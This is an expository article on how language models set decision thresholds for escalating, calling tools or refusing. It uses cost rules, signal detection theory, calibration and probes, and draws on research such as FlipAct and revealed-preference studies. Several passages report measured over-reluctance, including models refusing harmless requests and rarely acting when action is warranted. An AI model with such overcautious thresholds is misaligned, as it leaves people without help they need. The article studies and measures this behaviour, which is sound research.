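# Why language models that recognise a problem still act at the wrong threshold

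## Probabilities, costs and the threshold for acting

Companies use language models to sort medical complaints, moderate posts, screen security alerts and carry out tasks with other software. Each of these jobs requires estimating the probability that a case is serious and deciding how high that probability must be before acting. This cut-off is called the decision threshold. A model can estimate the probabilities well and still send too few or too many cases onward because it applies the wrong threshold. Researchers in decision theory and the psychology of perception developed tools for telling bad estimates from bad thresholds decades before language models existed.

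Suppose a patient describes chest pain to a medical chatbot. The chance of an emergency is 20%, and a missed emergency does ten times as much harm as a needless referral to hospital. If a needless referral does 1 unit of harm, referring the patient has an expected harm of 0.8, because there is an 80% chance that the referral is needless. Waiting has an expected harm of 2, because there is a 20% chance of 10 units of harm. Referral is much the better choice, even though this patient is probably fine. A model that correctly estimates the chance at 20%, but refers patients only when an emergency is more likely than not, will tell this patient to wait.

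### The rule and where it comes from

To escalate is to take the costlier, more cautious step: to send someone to emergency care, flag a post for review, raise an alert or hand a decision to a person. Write c_over for the cost of escalating a case that did not need it, and c_under for the cost of failing to escalate one that did. If p is the probability that the case needs escalation, escalating costs (1 − p) × c_over on average and holding back costs p × c_under. The two are equal at

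p* = c_over / (c_over + c_under)

and above that point escalation is cheaper. With costs of 1 and 10 the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Only the ratio matters, since doubling both costs changes nothing. If r is the cost ratio, c_under divided by c_over, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argues that a machine classifier should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's illustration, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment when the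 chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. The right threshold can thus vary between cases within the same task. Elkan adds that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and in effect use a 50% threshold for every case.

Medicine has the same formula in different notation, which goes back to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate it as a rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Few clinicians use it, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. The formula also assumes that the harm of missing the disease does not depend on how probable the disease is. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that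 the calculation counts the same harm twice when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurring blood clot.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to build test cases for language models. One describes a student who has passed none of nine first-year courses. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so offering support is right at any dropout risk above 9.1%. With the costs swapped, the threshold would be 91%.

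Each cost in the rule is how much worse a wrong choice is than the right one. Escalating a real emergency takes up a doctor's time, but that time is part of the right choice, so it does not count against escalating. Elkan warns that people who write costs down this way easily lose track of the baseline, and criticises the German credit dataset for this. Its table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to turning away a good customer, and 0 to a correct decision. These figures misstate the bank's gains and losses, because refusing a loan moves no money, whoever applied. The table still works for deciding whether to lend to one applicant, because it gives the same threshold as correct figures would: the bank should lend when the chance of repayment exceeds five in six.

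### Handing work back to a person

Taking differences in this way also brings in a rule that looks unlike the one above. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent, a language model that carries out tasks, which must either implement its own decision or pass it to a person. Passing it on always costs c_labour, the person's time. Implementing it costs nothing if the agent is right and c_wrong if it is wrong. If the agent is right with probability q, then acting alone is cheaper when

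q > 1 − c_labour / c_wrong.

With a mistake four times as costly as the person's time, the agent should act alone only above 75% confidence.

The same rule can be written in terms of p = 1 − q, the probability that the decision is wrong and so needs a person. Handing over a decision the agent had right wastes c_labour, so c_over = c_labour. Acting on a wrong decision costs c_wrong, but handing it over would have cost c_labour, so c_under = c_wrong − c_labour. The general threshold, c_over / (c_over + c_under), becomes c_labour / c_wrong. If a mistake costs four times as much as a handover, handing over when the chance of error exceeds 25% is the same policy as acting alone when confidence exceeds 75%. The phrase "four times as costly" can mislead here, because the cost ratio c_under / c_over is 3 after c_labour is subtracted from c_wrong.

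### Measuring skill apart from readiness to act

The cost rule specifies what a model should do. Researchers use signal detection theory to describe what a model actually does. Green and Swets laid out the theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* for observers who must say whether a faint signal is present.

The hit rate, H, is the share of cases needing action in which the model acts. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of cases not needing action in which it acts anyway. Lowering the threshold for acting raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case needing action ranks above a randomly chosen case that does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

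The theory pictures the evidence in each case as a single number. Over many cases, the numbers for emergencies form one bell curve and those for harmless complaints form another, of the same width but lower down the scale. The observer escalates whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Two quantities describe the arrangement:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. So d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and it measures discrimination. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means reluctance to give the response in question, and a negative c means readiness.

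Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal. The rates are 78% and 35%, the corresponding z values are 0.784 and −0.385, and d′ is 1.17. The formula above gives c = −0.20, a slight bias towards answering yes. Landy reports a criterion of 0.385 for the same data because he measures it from the peak of the no-signal curve rather than from the midpoint between the two curves. Criteria from different publications can be compared only if they are measured from the same point.

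The simple formulas assume that the two curves have equal widths, which is doubtful for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small open models on factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The widths were unequal in all 42 conditions, and the difference was larger in the models with assistant training than in the one without. The formulas are therefore a convenient summary of a model's behaviour, but somewhat rough in detail.

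### Two models with the same skill

Suppose two models each assess the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are emergencies. Both models have d′ = 2, but Model A's criterion for referral is 0 and Model B's is +1. A missed emergency again counts as much as ten needless referrals. Referring everyone and referring no one, which need no model, serve as baselines.

| Policy | Hit rate | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals | Accuracy | Total cost |
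|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (c = 0) | 84% | 16 | 143 | 84% | 301 |
| Model B (c = +1) | 50% | 50 | 20 | 93% | 520 |
| Refer nobody | 0% | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Refer everybody | 100% | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

(Patient numbers are rounded; the costs come from the unrounded figures.)

Model B makes 70 errors and Model A makes 159, but Model B does far more harm because 50 of its errors are missed emergencies. Accuracy counts every error the same, and there are nine harmless complaints for each emergency, so a model can score well by rarely referring anyone. Even a model that referred nobody would be more accurate than Model A.

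Each model's criterion corresponds to a probability threshold. With this mix of patients, Model A refers when the chance of an emergency exceeds 10%, which is almost exactly the threshold given by the cost rule. Model B refers only when the chance exceeds 45%, which would be correct if a missed emergency were only 1.2 times as bad as a needless referral. Model B's criterion is also close to the one that maximises accuracy, which here is c = +1.10.

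A criterion of zero is not necessarily the best one, though. In Landy's account, the best criterion depends on how rare the signal is and on the payoffs, and the two effects add. Here emergencies are rare, which raises the best criterion, and misses are very harmful, which lowers it. These effects almost cancel, so the best criterion is −0.05. If only one patient in a hundred had an emergency, the best criterion would be about +1.15, while the threshold on probability would stay at 9.1%. A criterion measured on a test set that is half emergencies therefore cannot be applied unchanged in a clinic where they are rare. Landy gives airport baggage screeners and radiologists as examples of people whose targets are rare and whose misses are terrible, and reports that human observers set their criteria poorly when the odds are far from even.

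The best criterion also depends on how well the observer can distinguish signal from noise, measured by d′. In a simulation in Lynn and Barrett's *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (2014), the ideal criterion was 0.7 for an observer with d′ = 2.0 and 1.2 for an observer with d′ = 1.1, with the same costs and base rates. An observer with a lower d′ should rely more on the costs and base rates. An extreme criterion may therefore be a sensible response to weak evidence, and we can tell whether it is a fault only by comparing it with the costs.

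### What "conservative" means

Researchers describe criteria as liberal or conservative, but these words can have opposite meanings in different papers. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of when models use tools, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) call a positive criterion conservative, meaning that the model acts too seldom. They give the refusal of harmless requests as an example. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) use the same formulas but count refusal as the response, so a model that refuses too much has a liberal criterion. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), the "conservative fallback" is to act, by blocking a suspicious message.

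All of these uses are correct, but calling a threshold "high" or "low" means little unless the writer names the action, as in "a high threshold for refusing" or "a low threshold for referral". "Sensitivity" is also ambiguous, because psychologists use it for d′ and doctors use it for the hit rate.

### Three ways to go wrong

A model that escalates the wrong cases may have poor discrimination, miscalibrated probabilities or the wrong threshold. These faults can lead to similar numbers of missed cases, but they need different fixes.

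Poor discrimination means the model does not reliably rank emergencies above harmless complaints, and no cut-off can make up for that. In the example of 1,000 patients, a model with d′ = 1 and the best possible criterion would still have a cost of 584, which is higher than Model B's cost with a badly placed criterion. Such a model needs better information or training.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 turn out to have the condition. Brom and Weigang (2026) stress in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of predictions. It guarantees nothing about a single case, and it doesn't imply that a model can rank patients by risk. A model that gave every one of the 1,000 patients a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell any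 two apart, and with a threshold of 9.1% it would refer them all.

A model can also rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart-disease risk, tested on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the slightly higher AUC overstated risk. If both models used the usual 20% threshold for treatment, the well-calibrated one would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206.

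An error in a probability does harm only if it moves the probability across the threshold. The patient with the 20% risk goes to hospital whether the model reports 12% or 90%, so even an error of 70 points does no harm here. If the model reports 8%, an error of only 12 points, the patient wrongly stays at home, at an expected cost of 2 instead of 0.8 for referral. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) concludes more generally that average probability error does not determine the cost of decisions. In a worked example in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), the true risk is 40% and the correct threshold is one third, but an overconfident model, one that pushes its probabilities too far towards 0 or 1, reports 23% and does nothing.

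A model can rank cases well and give them the right probabilities but still act at the wrong threshold. For example, a chatbot might correctly put the chance of an emergency at 20% but act only when the chance reaches 50%. Neither retraining it to recognise emergencies nor correcting its probabilities would fix the threshold.

A researcher who sees only a model's actions cannot tell a wrong threshold from a constant bias in the model's probabilities. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that an agent which overstates its confidence by a fixed amount behaves as if its threshold for acting alone were lower by that amount. For example, an agent that should act alone above 75%, but overstates its confidence by ten percentage points, acts alone once the accurate probability passes 65%. To separate the two, a researcher needs both the model's choices and its elicited belief, which is the probability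 it reports when asked for one with no decision to make.

Common summary scores do not separate calibration from discrimination. Cacioli found that a Llama model had a lower calibration error than a Mistral model (0.089 against 0.112), so someone choosing by that score would have picked the Llama model, even though the Mistral model discriminated better.

### Where a language model gets its threshold

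For ordinary classifiers, Elkan recommended first learning the probabilities from the data as given, then separately computing each decision from those probabilities and the costs. Anyone can then inspect and change the threshold. A language model that answers "refer" or "wait" has no visible threshold, and its training determines how likely it is to give either answer.

Laubrock (2026) briefly describes the stages of that training in *Represented but misread*. In pretraining, the model learns from large bodies of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. During supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example dialogues, and further stages adjust it towards answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, and a hospital or a software firm can do more of it with its own examples. Brom and Weigang point out that neither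 pretraining nor preference training requires a stated probability to match how often the answer is right. Neither stage, in its standard form, requires anyone to write down how much harm a missed emergency does.

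## How a model's threshold is measured

Tests of when a model should act usually report a single accuracy score, which hides the threshold. When2Call tests whether a model calls a tool, meaning an outside function such as a flight-status lookup, only when it should. Some requests need the tool. On others, the model should ask for a missing detail, or say it cannot help because the tool it needs isn't available. Dong and colleagues ran the test on two small open models, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma scored 0.65 and Phi 0.64 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on requests that need the tool and requests that don't. But gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most requests.

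The criterion for calling the tool was +0.76 for gemma and −0.64 for Phi, and we can roughly estimate their error rates from these values. Given 100 requests that need the tool and 100 that do not, gemma would miss about 60 necessary calls and make 10 needless ones. Phi would miss about 14 and make 58. The totals are nearly equal, at 70 and 72 errors. If we count a missed call as five times as bad as a needless one, the weighted total is 310 for gemma and 128 for Phi. If we instead count a needless call as five times as bad, the totals are 110 for gemma and 304 for Phi.

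So d′ and c together describe the pair better than accuracy does. But c is hard to compare across tests, because its zero point is the midpoint between the two groups of examples chosen for each test. If the requests that don't need a tool are all near misses, the midpoint is higher than if they clearly don't need one, so the same cut-off gives a lower c. Dong and colleagues therefore built a test with a fixed zero.

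### A scale computed from the question

The test, FlipAct, describes an object or person in some physical state, names a tool and asks whether using it is a wise choice. The model answers Yes or No. The state is a whole number v, where 0 is normal and the words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously" mean one, two and three steps away from normal. The tool shifts the state by t steps. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings things:

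ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

Yes is correct when ΔU is above zero. Many of the questions come in sets of four, called quads, which combine two tools that have opposite effects with two opposite states:

| | Humidifier (t = +2) | Industrial dehumidifier (t = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (v = −2) | ΔU = +2, Yes | ΔU = −3, No |
| Dangerously wet room (v = +3) | ΔU = −2, No | ΔU = +3, Yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do. For a given tool, only the state of the room changes the answer, so a model that always approves of humidifiers gets one of the two humidifier questions wrong. The size of the effect can matter too. An ice bath cools by two steps, so it leaves a slightly hot person (v = +1) slightly cold (v = −1). ΔU is then 0, so the correct answer is No.

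Language models labelled the direction and strength of each tool, and a fixed rule computed the answers to the 1,880 questions from these labels. The strength labels are imprecise. When Dong and colleagues had a model from another family relabel a sample, it chose the same strength for only two thirds of the tools, though the two labels never differed by more than one step. Altering the labels at that rate made the tested models look more willing to act, so labelling errors cannot explain the reluctance that the test found.

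To summarise a model's answers, Dong and colleagues fit an S-shaped logistic curve to its share of Yes answers:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope, a, measures how sharply the answers change as the evidence grows, and corresponds to d′. The crossing point, τ, is the score at which the curve reaches 50%, and corresponds to the criterion. A positive τ means the model answers Yes less often than it should under the rule. For example, with a = 0.5 and τ = 2, a model would approve 12% of actions at ΔU = −2, 38% at +1 and 50% at +2.

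Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models from fifteen families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 39 of them without step-by-step reasoning, and 21 of these gave answers regular enough to determine τ well. Eighteen of the 21 were reluctant to act. Within a family, larger models usually had steeper slopes. For example, the slope, a, was 0.34 for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.58 for the one with 32 billion. The slope also correlated with d′ on three of four other tests of when to act, at 0.67 to 0.70, which suggests that the slope measures a real skill.

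Models of the same size can have different crossing points. Mistral released two versions of its 24-billion-parameter Small model in 2025, and the crossing point was +2.18 for the January version and −1.10 for the June version. The January version approved about 44% of the helpful actions and 22% of the others. The June version approved more of both, about 76% and 48%. Their overall accuracies were similar, at 61% and 64%. The difference in crossing point presumably comes from training.

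### What the crossing point measures

The formula for ΔU suggests that τ is an amount of evidence, so that a model with τ = 2 would need an action to be twice as helpful as one with τ = 1. The answers do not support this reading. These are the median shares of Yes answers among the 21 models:

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

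The share jumps between −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. No model approved actions reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The models respond to whether a tool pushes in the right direction, but hardly at all to how much good it does.

Models also accept actions with a score of 0 about as often as helpful ones, so the jump comes one step too early. These actions all overshoot slightly, like the ice bath. Dong and colleagues cannot tell whether the models are wrong or the rule is too strict. The models approved fewer actions when the object was already in its normal state or the tool had no power supply, so they do not accept every harmless action.

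In 9 of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers stays below half at every score. The fitted logistic curve still crosses 50%, so τ for these models comes from the curve's shape. A step function that switches where ΔU changes sign predicts new answers about as well as the logistic curve.

The crossing point also mixes reluctance with skill. Dong and colleagues found that it almost exactly follows the criterion divided by discrimination:

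τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 × c / d′

If two models had the same criterion of 0.5 but d′ values of 1 and 2, their crossing points would thus be about 1.5 and 0.7. So part of the fall in τ as models in a family get larger reflects better discrimination. Dong and colleagues recommend using only the sign and rank of τ. FlipAct is useful mainly because every model answers the same questions, and the difficulty of those questions does not depend on which facts they test.

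### Working back from choices to costs

The cost rule is stated in probabilities, which FlipAct does not measure. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use the model's own stated probabilities as the evidence scale. They borrow from economics the idea of revealed preference, which is that people's choices show what they value, whatever they say about it.

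The researchers query the model twice about each patient. In one query, they describe the patient and ask only for the probability of a disease, which gives the elicited belief. In a separate query, they give the same description and ask whether the model can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They then look for the loss function that best explains the decisions, given the beliefs.

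With two options, the calculation is the cost rule run backwards. Suppose a model escalates half of the cases to which it gives probability p. If its choices follow expected costs, p is its threshold, and solving the rule for the cost ratio gives

c_under / c_over = (1 − p) / p

A model whose escalation rate crosses 50% at p = 0.25 behaves as if a missed case were three times as bad as a needless escalation, a ratio of 3. A crossing at 0.5 implies a ratio of 1, and a crossing at 0.1 implies a ratio of 9. The ratio changes quickly at low probabilities. Moving the crossing from 0.50 to 0.45 raises it only from 1 to 1.2, but moving it from 0.10 to 0.05 raises it from 9 to 19. When the threshold is low, reporting the crossing with its uncertainty is better than reporting the ratio alone.

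Real choices are not perfectly regular, so Yamin and colleagues fit a standard model of noisy choice, in which an option becomes less likely as its expected cost rises. With two options, this model becomes another logistic curve:

P(escalate) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c_over + c_under)(p − p*)))

Here p* is the threshold from the cost rule. The curve has the same form as the one for FlipAct, with the elicited belief in place of ΔU. A larger sum of fitted costs makes the curve steeper, which means the model applies its threshold more consistently. For example, a model with fitted costs of 5 and 15 has the same threshold of 0.25 as a model with costs of 1 and 3, but at p = 0.40 the first escalates 95% of cases and the second only 65%. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, which adds the cost of deferral as a third quantity to fit.

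The researchers applied the method to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four diagnostic tasks. The fitted costs correctly predicted 61% of decisions for Llama and 82% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, with the other results in between. The models therefore behaved only partly as if they had fixed costs. When the researchers asked the models what the costs should be, the answers predicted 24% to 58% of decisions. This comparison favours the fitted costs, because they come from the same decisions they predict, but a model's description of its costs is still a poor guide to its threshold.

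The method depends on the elicited beliefs, but random errors in those beliefs have little effect on the result. When the decision prompt mentioned no costs or probabilities, adding noise that shifted the beliefs by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Averaging five answers for each patient changed the ratio by less than 2%.

A constant bias is more troublesome. If a model acts on a probability of 25% but reports 35%, a true cost ratio of 3 will look like 1.9. Neither the noise nor the averaging reveals this bias. Mentioning costs when asking for the probability can also change the answer, so it is safer to leave them out. Repeated answers to the plain question typically differed by about 0.10, but adding costs shifted them by 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model.

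The method also needs a model's decisions to vary. In some tasks, several models deferred on almost every patient, so their fitted cost of deferral was close to zero. This shows only that their threshold for deferring lies below nearly all the cases, as with the FlipAct models whose answers never reach 50%.

### What calibration error leaves out

Checking the accuracy of a model's stated probabilities is not enough to measure its threshold. The usual score for accuracy is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Cacioli objects that this score mixes discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, with the model's general level of confidence.

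Calibration error is also the same whether a model overstates or understates every risk by ten points. With the same cut-off, a model that overstates risk escalates too many cases, and one that understates it escalates too few.

Cacioli's example, a comparison of a Llama and a Mistral model, is weaker than the general argument because it is unclear which model discriminated better. The Mistral model had the higher d_a (1.97 against 1.39), a version of d′ that allows for curves of unequal width, but the Llama model had the higher AUC (0.773 against 0.713). Cacioli warns that the Mistral estimate of d_a depends heavily on how the analysis groups the answers, and that a more reliable grouping gives about 1.5.

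Unequal widths also make the simple d′ misleading, because it then changes with the cut-off even when the observer's ability stays the same. Suppose the curve for harmless complaints is 0.6 times as wide as the curve for emergencies, a ratio within the range Cacioli found for right and wrong answers. Let the peaks be 1.5 apart, measured in standard deviations of the narrower curve. A lenient cut-off might give a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, so d′ is 1.1. A strict one might give 27% and 0.6%, so d′ is 1.9.

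Dong and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a Qwen model to act more readily. Its d′ on one test rose by 0.72, while its AUC hardly changed. AUC is safer because it covers every cut-off, but it requires a graded measure, such as a stated probability, rather than Yes or No answers.

AUC can also show whether a model misses cases because its threshold is too high or because it ranks them badly. In a pilot study by Laubrock, four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model recognised more than 16% of the AI messages with any version of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked the messages fairly well (AUC 0.69 to 0.90), so a lower threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than the actual AI messages (AUC 0.20 to 0.34), so lowering its threshold would mostly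 have flagged messages written by people.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, needs to stay fixed during a comparison. Cacioli expected it to shift only the criterion. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 did shift the criterion but also raised AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models answered fewer questions correctly.

### Reluctance or a preference for "No"

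In FlipAct, Yes always means acting, so a model that simply prefers the word "No" will look reluctant to act. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across several tasks in English, several models leaned towards answering "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing, whereas people tend to lean towards agreement. The results for German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

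Dong and colleagues checked for this preference by reversing the question. They asked 16 of the models whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and whether it would be a mistake. A "No" to any of these is a vote for acting. A preference for "No" therefore raises the crossing point in the original wording and lowers it in the reversed ones:

τ(original) = τ_d + b

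τ(reversed) = τ_d − b

Half the sum of the two crossing points gives τ_d, the reluctance to act, and half their difference gives b, the preference for "No". For Qwen3.5-27B, the original crossing point was +3.07 and the reversed one averaged about −3.4, which gives a τ_d of −0.17. The model looked very reluctant in the original wording and very eager in the reversed ones because it mostly answered "No" to all of them. The gemma-2-27b model had crossing points of +2.50 and about +3.1, so it was reluctant to act and did not just prefer "No".

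Four of the 16 models, three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B, looked reluctant because they preferred to answer "No". The other twelve still had a positive τ_d, but the evidence is firm for only the seven whose τ_d kept the same sign in all three reversed wordings. For the remaining five, some reversed questions gave unusable answers or the opposite sign. At least 15 of the 16 models still looked reluctant under each of five rephrasings that did not reverse the question.

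A different check used JEV, a commercial model that returns the probability that a statement is true and writes no text. Its crossing point was +1.35, even though it could not favour one answer word over another. This is only one model, but it shows that reluctance can occur without a preference for the word "No".

### One threshold or many

If each model had a single threshold, a model that is reluctant on FlipAct should also be reluctant on other tests. There is little sign of this in the results. Among 18 models, the correlation between τ and the criterion was −0.01 on When2Call, −0.02 on a test of whether a problem contains enough information to solve, and +0.19 on another test of tool use. It was +0.51 on BFCL, a test of function calling, but fell to +0.21 without the three models that had the lowest τ.

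These figures are weak evidence against a common threshold, because they could easily hide a real connection. There are only eighteen models, and most of their crossing points lie close together. The tests also have different midpoints, and τ is divided by discrimination while c is not.

Some evidence suggests that models have a general tendency to act or hold back, even if a model's criterion on one test does not predict its criterion on another. Within FlipAct, models that approved more harmful actions also approved more slight overshoots, with a rank correlation of 0.88. When Dong and colleagues trained four models to act more readily on FlipAct, the models' criteria on six other tests also moved towards acting.

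Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes. Their analysis implies that differences between models accounted for about 40 times as much of the variation in the criterion for refusing as differences between types of prompt did. Some of this gap may arise because three of the models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, all from one of the two sets.

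The prompt's wording still shifted the criterion in the same direction for all 13 models. The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing. At a typical d′ of 2.4, a model would refuse about 74% of unsafe requests at the first criterion and 82% at the second.

The measured threshold also depends on the options available to the model. When JEV had to judge whether calling a tool was right on When2Call, its criterion was −1.15, a strong readiness to call. When it could choose between calling, asking for details and declining, the criterion was +0.02, because it now asked for details on many requests that had seemed to justify a call. Showing a model its own probability estimate can also change its choices. When Yamin and colleagues added this estimate to the decision prompt, the models deferred less often, although the estimate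 came from the same model and the same facts.

Reasoning step by step lowered Qwen3.5-27B's crossing point from +2.67 to +1.57 but slightly raised Qwen3-32B's. Technical details can also affect the measurement. The January Mistral model had a criterion of −0.04 in one run of When2Call and +0.39 in another, which used a smaller sample and cut replies off after 8 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 64. Dong and colleagues counted unreadable replies as decisions not to act, so the shorter limit may explain part of the difference.

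A model therefore seems to have a general readiness to act that shifts with the task, the wording and the options. A threshold from a public test can suggest what to expect but cannot replace measuring it in the system where the model will work.

### A procedure for practitioners

Someone who wants to measure a model's threshold for, say, referring patients could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect cases with known outcomes from the intended setting, including borderline ones.** With 100 cases that need referral and 100 that do not, the margin of error on c is about ±0.2 for a model with d′ near 2. With 15 of each it is more than ±0.5.

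2. **Ask for the decision exactly as the finished system will.** Use the same prompt, options, temperature and reasoning setting. Count unreadable replies separately, so that they do not pass for decisions to wait.

3. **Ask for the probability in a fresh conversation, without mentioning costs or a decision.** Repeat the question about five times for each case and average the answers.

4. **Check the probabilities against the outcomes.** If the AUC is near 0.5 or below it, moving the threshold will not help. If the AUC is good, compare the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies.

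5. **Find the probability at which the model refers half of the patients.** Plot the share of referrals against the stated probability and fit a logistic curve. If the share never reaches one half, report that the threshold lies above the range of the data. If it never falls below one half, the threshold lies below the range.

6. **Reverse the question.** Ask whether it would be safe for the patient to stay at home, so that "No" now means referral. If the crossing point moves a lot, the answer word or the wording is affecting the result.

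7. **Compare the crossing point with the threshold from the cost rule.** Correct it for miscalibration first. If the model crosses at a stated 25%, but only 15% of such patients turn out to be emergencies, its real threshold is 15% and the implied cost ratio is 5.7 rather than 3. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold should be 9.1%, so this model still refers too few patients.

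## Correct judgements lost at the output

A language model's judgement passes through several stages before it becomes a word. The model splits the prompt into tokens and processes them in a few dozen layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. From the last hidden state, the model computes a score, or logit, for each token it could write next. On a yes/no question, the difference between two of these scores is the logit margin:

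m = score(YES) − score(NO)

If the model picks whichever of the two words scores higher, it answers YES when the margin m is above zero and NO when m is below zero. The answer therefore shows the sign of m but not its size.

If we ignore all other words, the probability of YES is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Answering YES when m is above zero therefore sets a threshold of 50%. To set a different threshold t, a developer can require m to exceed ln(t / (1 − t)), which is about 2.2 for a threshold of 90%. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) does this by subtracting that number from the score of one answer word, using a setting in OpenAI's API. The probability that the model outputs YES may differ from the probability that YES is correct.

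### What a linear probe can show

Researchers train a linear probe to find out whether a hidden state contains some piece of information. They record the hidden states for cases with known answers, such as true and false statements, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers in each hidden state that separates the two groups. They then test the probe on new cases. The logit margin is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, but its weights come from the model's own training instead of being fitted to these known answers.

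An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property of interest, and that later layers may not use what it detects. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

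Information that a linear probe fails to find may still be present in the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear ones. Even when a probe succeeds, it does not identify what to change in the model. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two methods of separating types of medical error were almost equally accurate, at 51.2% and 51.5%, but relied on clearly different directions in the hidden state.

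### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) followed a judgement through these stages in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They gave the model a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The others each differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, which usually added or removed a negation.

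The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also accepted 503 more invalid conclusions, which the researchers had generated with fixed rules. Its answers don't show whether it can tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%, and d′ and c cannot be calculated from these rates.

But a probe on the model's 18th layer separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for types of argument absent from its training data. The logit margin had an AUC of 0.89, so most of the information reached the final scores. The answers lost it because all 1,200 margins were above zero, the point at which the answer changes, so every answer was YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions form bell curves of equal width, the criterion for answering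 YES is about −6. A criterion of −0.64 was enough to make Phi-3.5-mini call tools on most requests.

The probe succeeded partly by recognising implausible sentences, since its AUC was still 0.82 without the premises. But some invalid conclusions used the same words as valid ones and only swapped who did what to whom. For these, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the hidden states contained information about whether the conclusion followed.

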